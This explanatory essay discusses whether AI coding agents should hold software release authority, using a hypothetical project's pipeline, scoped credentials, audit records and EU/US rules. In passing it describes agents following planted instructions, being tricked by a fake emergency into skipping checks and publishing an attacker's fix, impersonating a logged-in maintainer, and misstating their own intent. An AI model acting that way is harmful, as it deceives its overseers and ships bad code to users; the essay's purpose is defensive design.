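*AuthorityLens* (2026) includes a similar arrangement in a set of test tasks for agents. The agent must request trusted build evidence from a fixed workflow and get the resulting product deployed without changing the admission policy. The system must also reject products with an invalid signer or provenance. Testing for rejection is essential because a service that accepts everything would also accept every valid build. Marta could test her service by occasionally submitting an archive with the wrong provenance.

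### Permissions for one task

Many people share their own passwords or long-lived keys with agents because it is the quickest way to get started. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this makes it impossible to tell the agent's actions from the person's. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials that cover only what the task requires.

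For tidetable, a permission could cover one issue and one pull request and expire after two hours. If the agent follows planted instructions to alter another project or return the next day, the permission won't work. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, that agent should get no more authority than its part requires. These limits don't prevent an agent from putting bad code in the one pull request it is allowed to open.

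### A record of the agent, its operator and its instruction

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out that a project's Git history shows what changed but not which model an agent used, which tools it called or who was accountable. They add that there is no widely adopted standard for recording these details. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for managing releases, but their description of Git is accurate.

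Some products record part of this information. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) reports that a commit by GitHub's Copilot agent lists the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session log. Devin, another coding agent, commits under a bot's name, while comments that a user writes through its review page appear under the user's name.

Tidetable's record should include the agent and model version, Marta's name as operator, the exact instruction, the permission she granted and the resulting commit. The program that starts the agent should write this record and store it where the agent can't change it.

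NIST is still working out what such a record should contain. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to make agents log their "actions and intent" in a way that others can verify. Actions are easier to log this way, because GitHub's system already records them at the firewall and at the programs that forward the agent's requests. An agent's account of its own intent may be false, so an investigator would do better to compare the agent's actions with Marta's instruction.

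### Tidetable 2.4.4

Suppose a user reports that tidetable shows high water an hour late on the day the clocks change. Marta reads the report and assigns it to the agent. The agent writes a fix and a test, then requests a pull request. The second job checks the patch and opens the pull request as a draft.

Because an agent wrote the change, Marta and Joon both review it, and they approve the exact commit after the tests pass. Marta chooses the version number and starts the release workflow. A fixed job builds the archive, an outside rebuilder gets the same digest, and the signing service confirms that all its conditions are met. The publishing job uploads the archive to npm's queue. On his phone, Joon compares the archive's digest with the rebuilder's and approves the release.

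The agent's permissions at each step are:

| Step | May read | May change | May request | May approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | Source code and the assigned issue | Its temporary copy of the source | One pull request | Nothing |
| Review | Comments and test results | Its temporary copy of the source | A revision of that pull request | Nothing |
| Build | The log, after the build ends | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
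| Signing | Whether the service signed or refused | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publishing | The public package page | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| After release | The release and its list of changes | Nothing | An edit to the release description | Nothing |

If the build fails, Marta can give the agent the log as a new task. Any repair it proposes has to go through review like the original fix.

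### What remains exposed

Separating the identities limits who can release a change but doesn't improve the review, so a harmful change can still pass every check. Suppose the correction also makes tidetable overestimate the depth at low water in one harbour. The tests don't cover that harbour, and both maintainers miss the error. The rebuilder gets the same digest, the service signs the archive, Joon approves it, and a ferry may run aground.

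The design also depends on which accounts can change its rules. An intruder with the powers of LiteLLM's stolen owner token could alter the workflow and the branch protections, as well as the signing policy if the same account controlled it.

An agent on a maintainer's computer could also bypass these controls. NIST warns that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person. If Marta uses a coding agent on her laptop while she is logged in to GitHub, that agent may be able to approve the pipeline agent's change in her name. Joon should keep his second factor on a device that no agent can use.

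### Whether an agent should hold release authority

Supporters of giving agents release authority can point out that many maintainers are overworked volunteers, and that a finished security fix protects nobody until one of them releases it. An agent can apply the same checks at any hour. Human approval may also add little protection, since an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment.

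The main objection is that one failure can reach thousands of programs, or many projects at once if they all use the same agent.

It would also be unclear who was responsible. Kainan and Hershman argue that nobody can hold a process accountable if it disappears when its session ends. Marta could say that she never saw the release, and the agent's developer could say that Marta had configured the agent badly. A good record would show what each of them had done, but not how to divide the blame.

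The objections to letting an agent publish directly are stronger for a widely used package. Joon approves only about one release a month, so the evidence of careless approval applies less to him. The maintainers also save most of their time when the agent writes the fix, the tests and the description, none of which requires release authority. Direct publishing is easier to defend for a package with few users, or for test versions under a separate name that nobody installs automatically.

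### Urgent patches

The case for an agent is strongest when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Suppose they break into r programs an hour through a flaw in tidetable, and waiting for Joon delays the fix by t hours. Let q be the chance that the agent releases something harmful that Joon would have stopped, and n the number of programs that such a release would harm. Letting the agent publish then does less expected harm than waiting if

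qn < rt

With r = 3, t = 8 and n = 1,000, 24 programs are lost while the agent waits for Joon to wake up, so it should publish only if q is below 2.4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured q for real releases. The formula also assumes that users install the fix at once. If they wait a day before accepting any new version, publishing eight hours sooner helps less.

An attacker can also try to raise q by inventing an emergency. A convincing report of an attack in progress might persuade an agent to skip checks and publish the attacker's "fix". Only a person, or at least a system that doesn't rely on text from strangers, should therefore be able to declare an emergency.

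Maintainers can reduce the delay without giving the agent release authority. The agent can have the patch, tests and rebuild ready before Joon wakes up, so that only his approval is missing. A third maintainer in another time zone could approve the release sooner. The agent could also draft a warning for a maintainer to post, telling users how to switch off the vulnerable feature.

It would be safer to let an agent stop releases than make them. One of the tasks in *AuthorityLens* is to freeze a release chain so that existing credentials and waiting jobs can't deploy anything, while the current version stays in place. If tidetable's agent did this by mistake, users would keep the version they had. But an attacker who wanted to block a security fix could try to trigger a freeze, so Marta and Joon need a way to lift it quickly.

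### Binding duties in the EU

The EU Cyber Resilience Act legally binds manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as the preamble's example of an attacker putting malicious code into the channel that a manufacturer uses for security updates.

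Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, distribute updates securely and, where applicable, install security updates automatically unless users opt out. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act has provisions for products that are also high-risk AI systems, but none specifically for agents that help make or release a product. It doesn't ban agents from publishing or require a person to approve each release. The duties fall on the manufacturer either way, so it couldn't avoid them by showing that its agent had acted alone. This makes the manufacturer responsible for reporting and repairing the damage, but doesn't determine how it and the agent's developer should share the cost.

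Marta and Joon are probably outside the act if they maintain tidetable as volunteers and don't make money from it. The act does cover a company that sells a navigation device containing tidetable, and from December 2027 the company will have to exercise due diligence when choosing such components. It might reasonably ask whether an agent can publish tidetable without a person's approval.

### Official advice

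On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which specifically addresses AI agents. CISA published it with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. As guidance, it creates no legal duties of its own.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on how to secure them. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that several companies wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials and limited authority, and wanted a way to revoke agents' access at machine speed. The companies broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines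 are a foundation but don't fully cover agents.

The concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues followed in February. One of its possible use cases is authorization in deployment pipelines that use AI agents, which is close to tidetable's situation. But the proposed project would focus on agents inside organisations and would initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Galluzzo (2026) says in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November the NCCoE was still collecting comments and had not yet published its planned practice guide.

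NIST also has general advice on secure development, the Secure Software Development Framework, which organisations outside government can use voluntarily. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposed an update that describes the results producers should achieve without prescribing particular tools. Under a new practice, producers would test updates, deliver them responsibly and preferably let customers control them. NIST planned to finish this version by the end of March 2026, but at the end of May its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final. A companion document covers how developers build AI models, so Marta and Joon wouldn't learn from it what an agent should be allowed to do in their pipeline.
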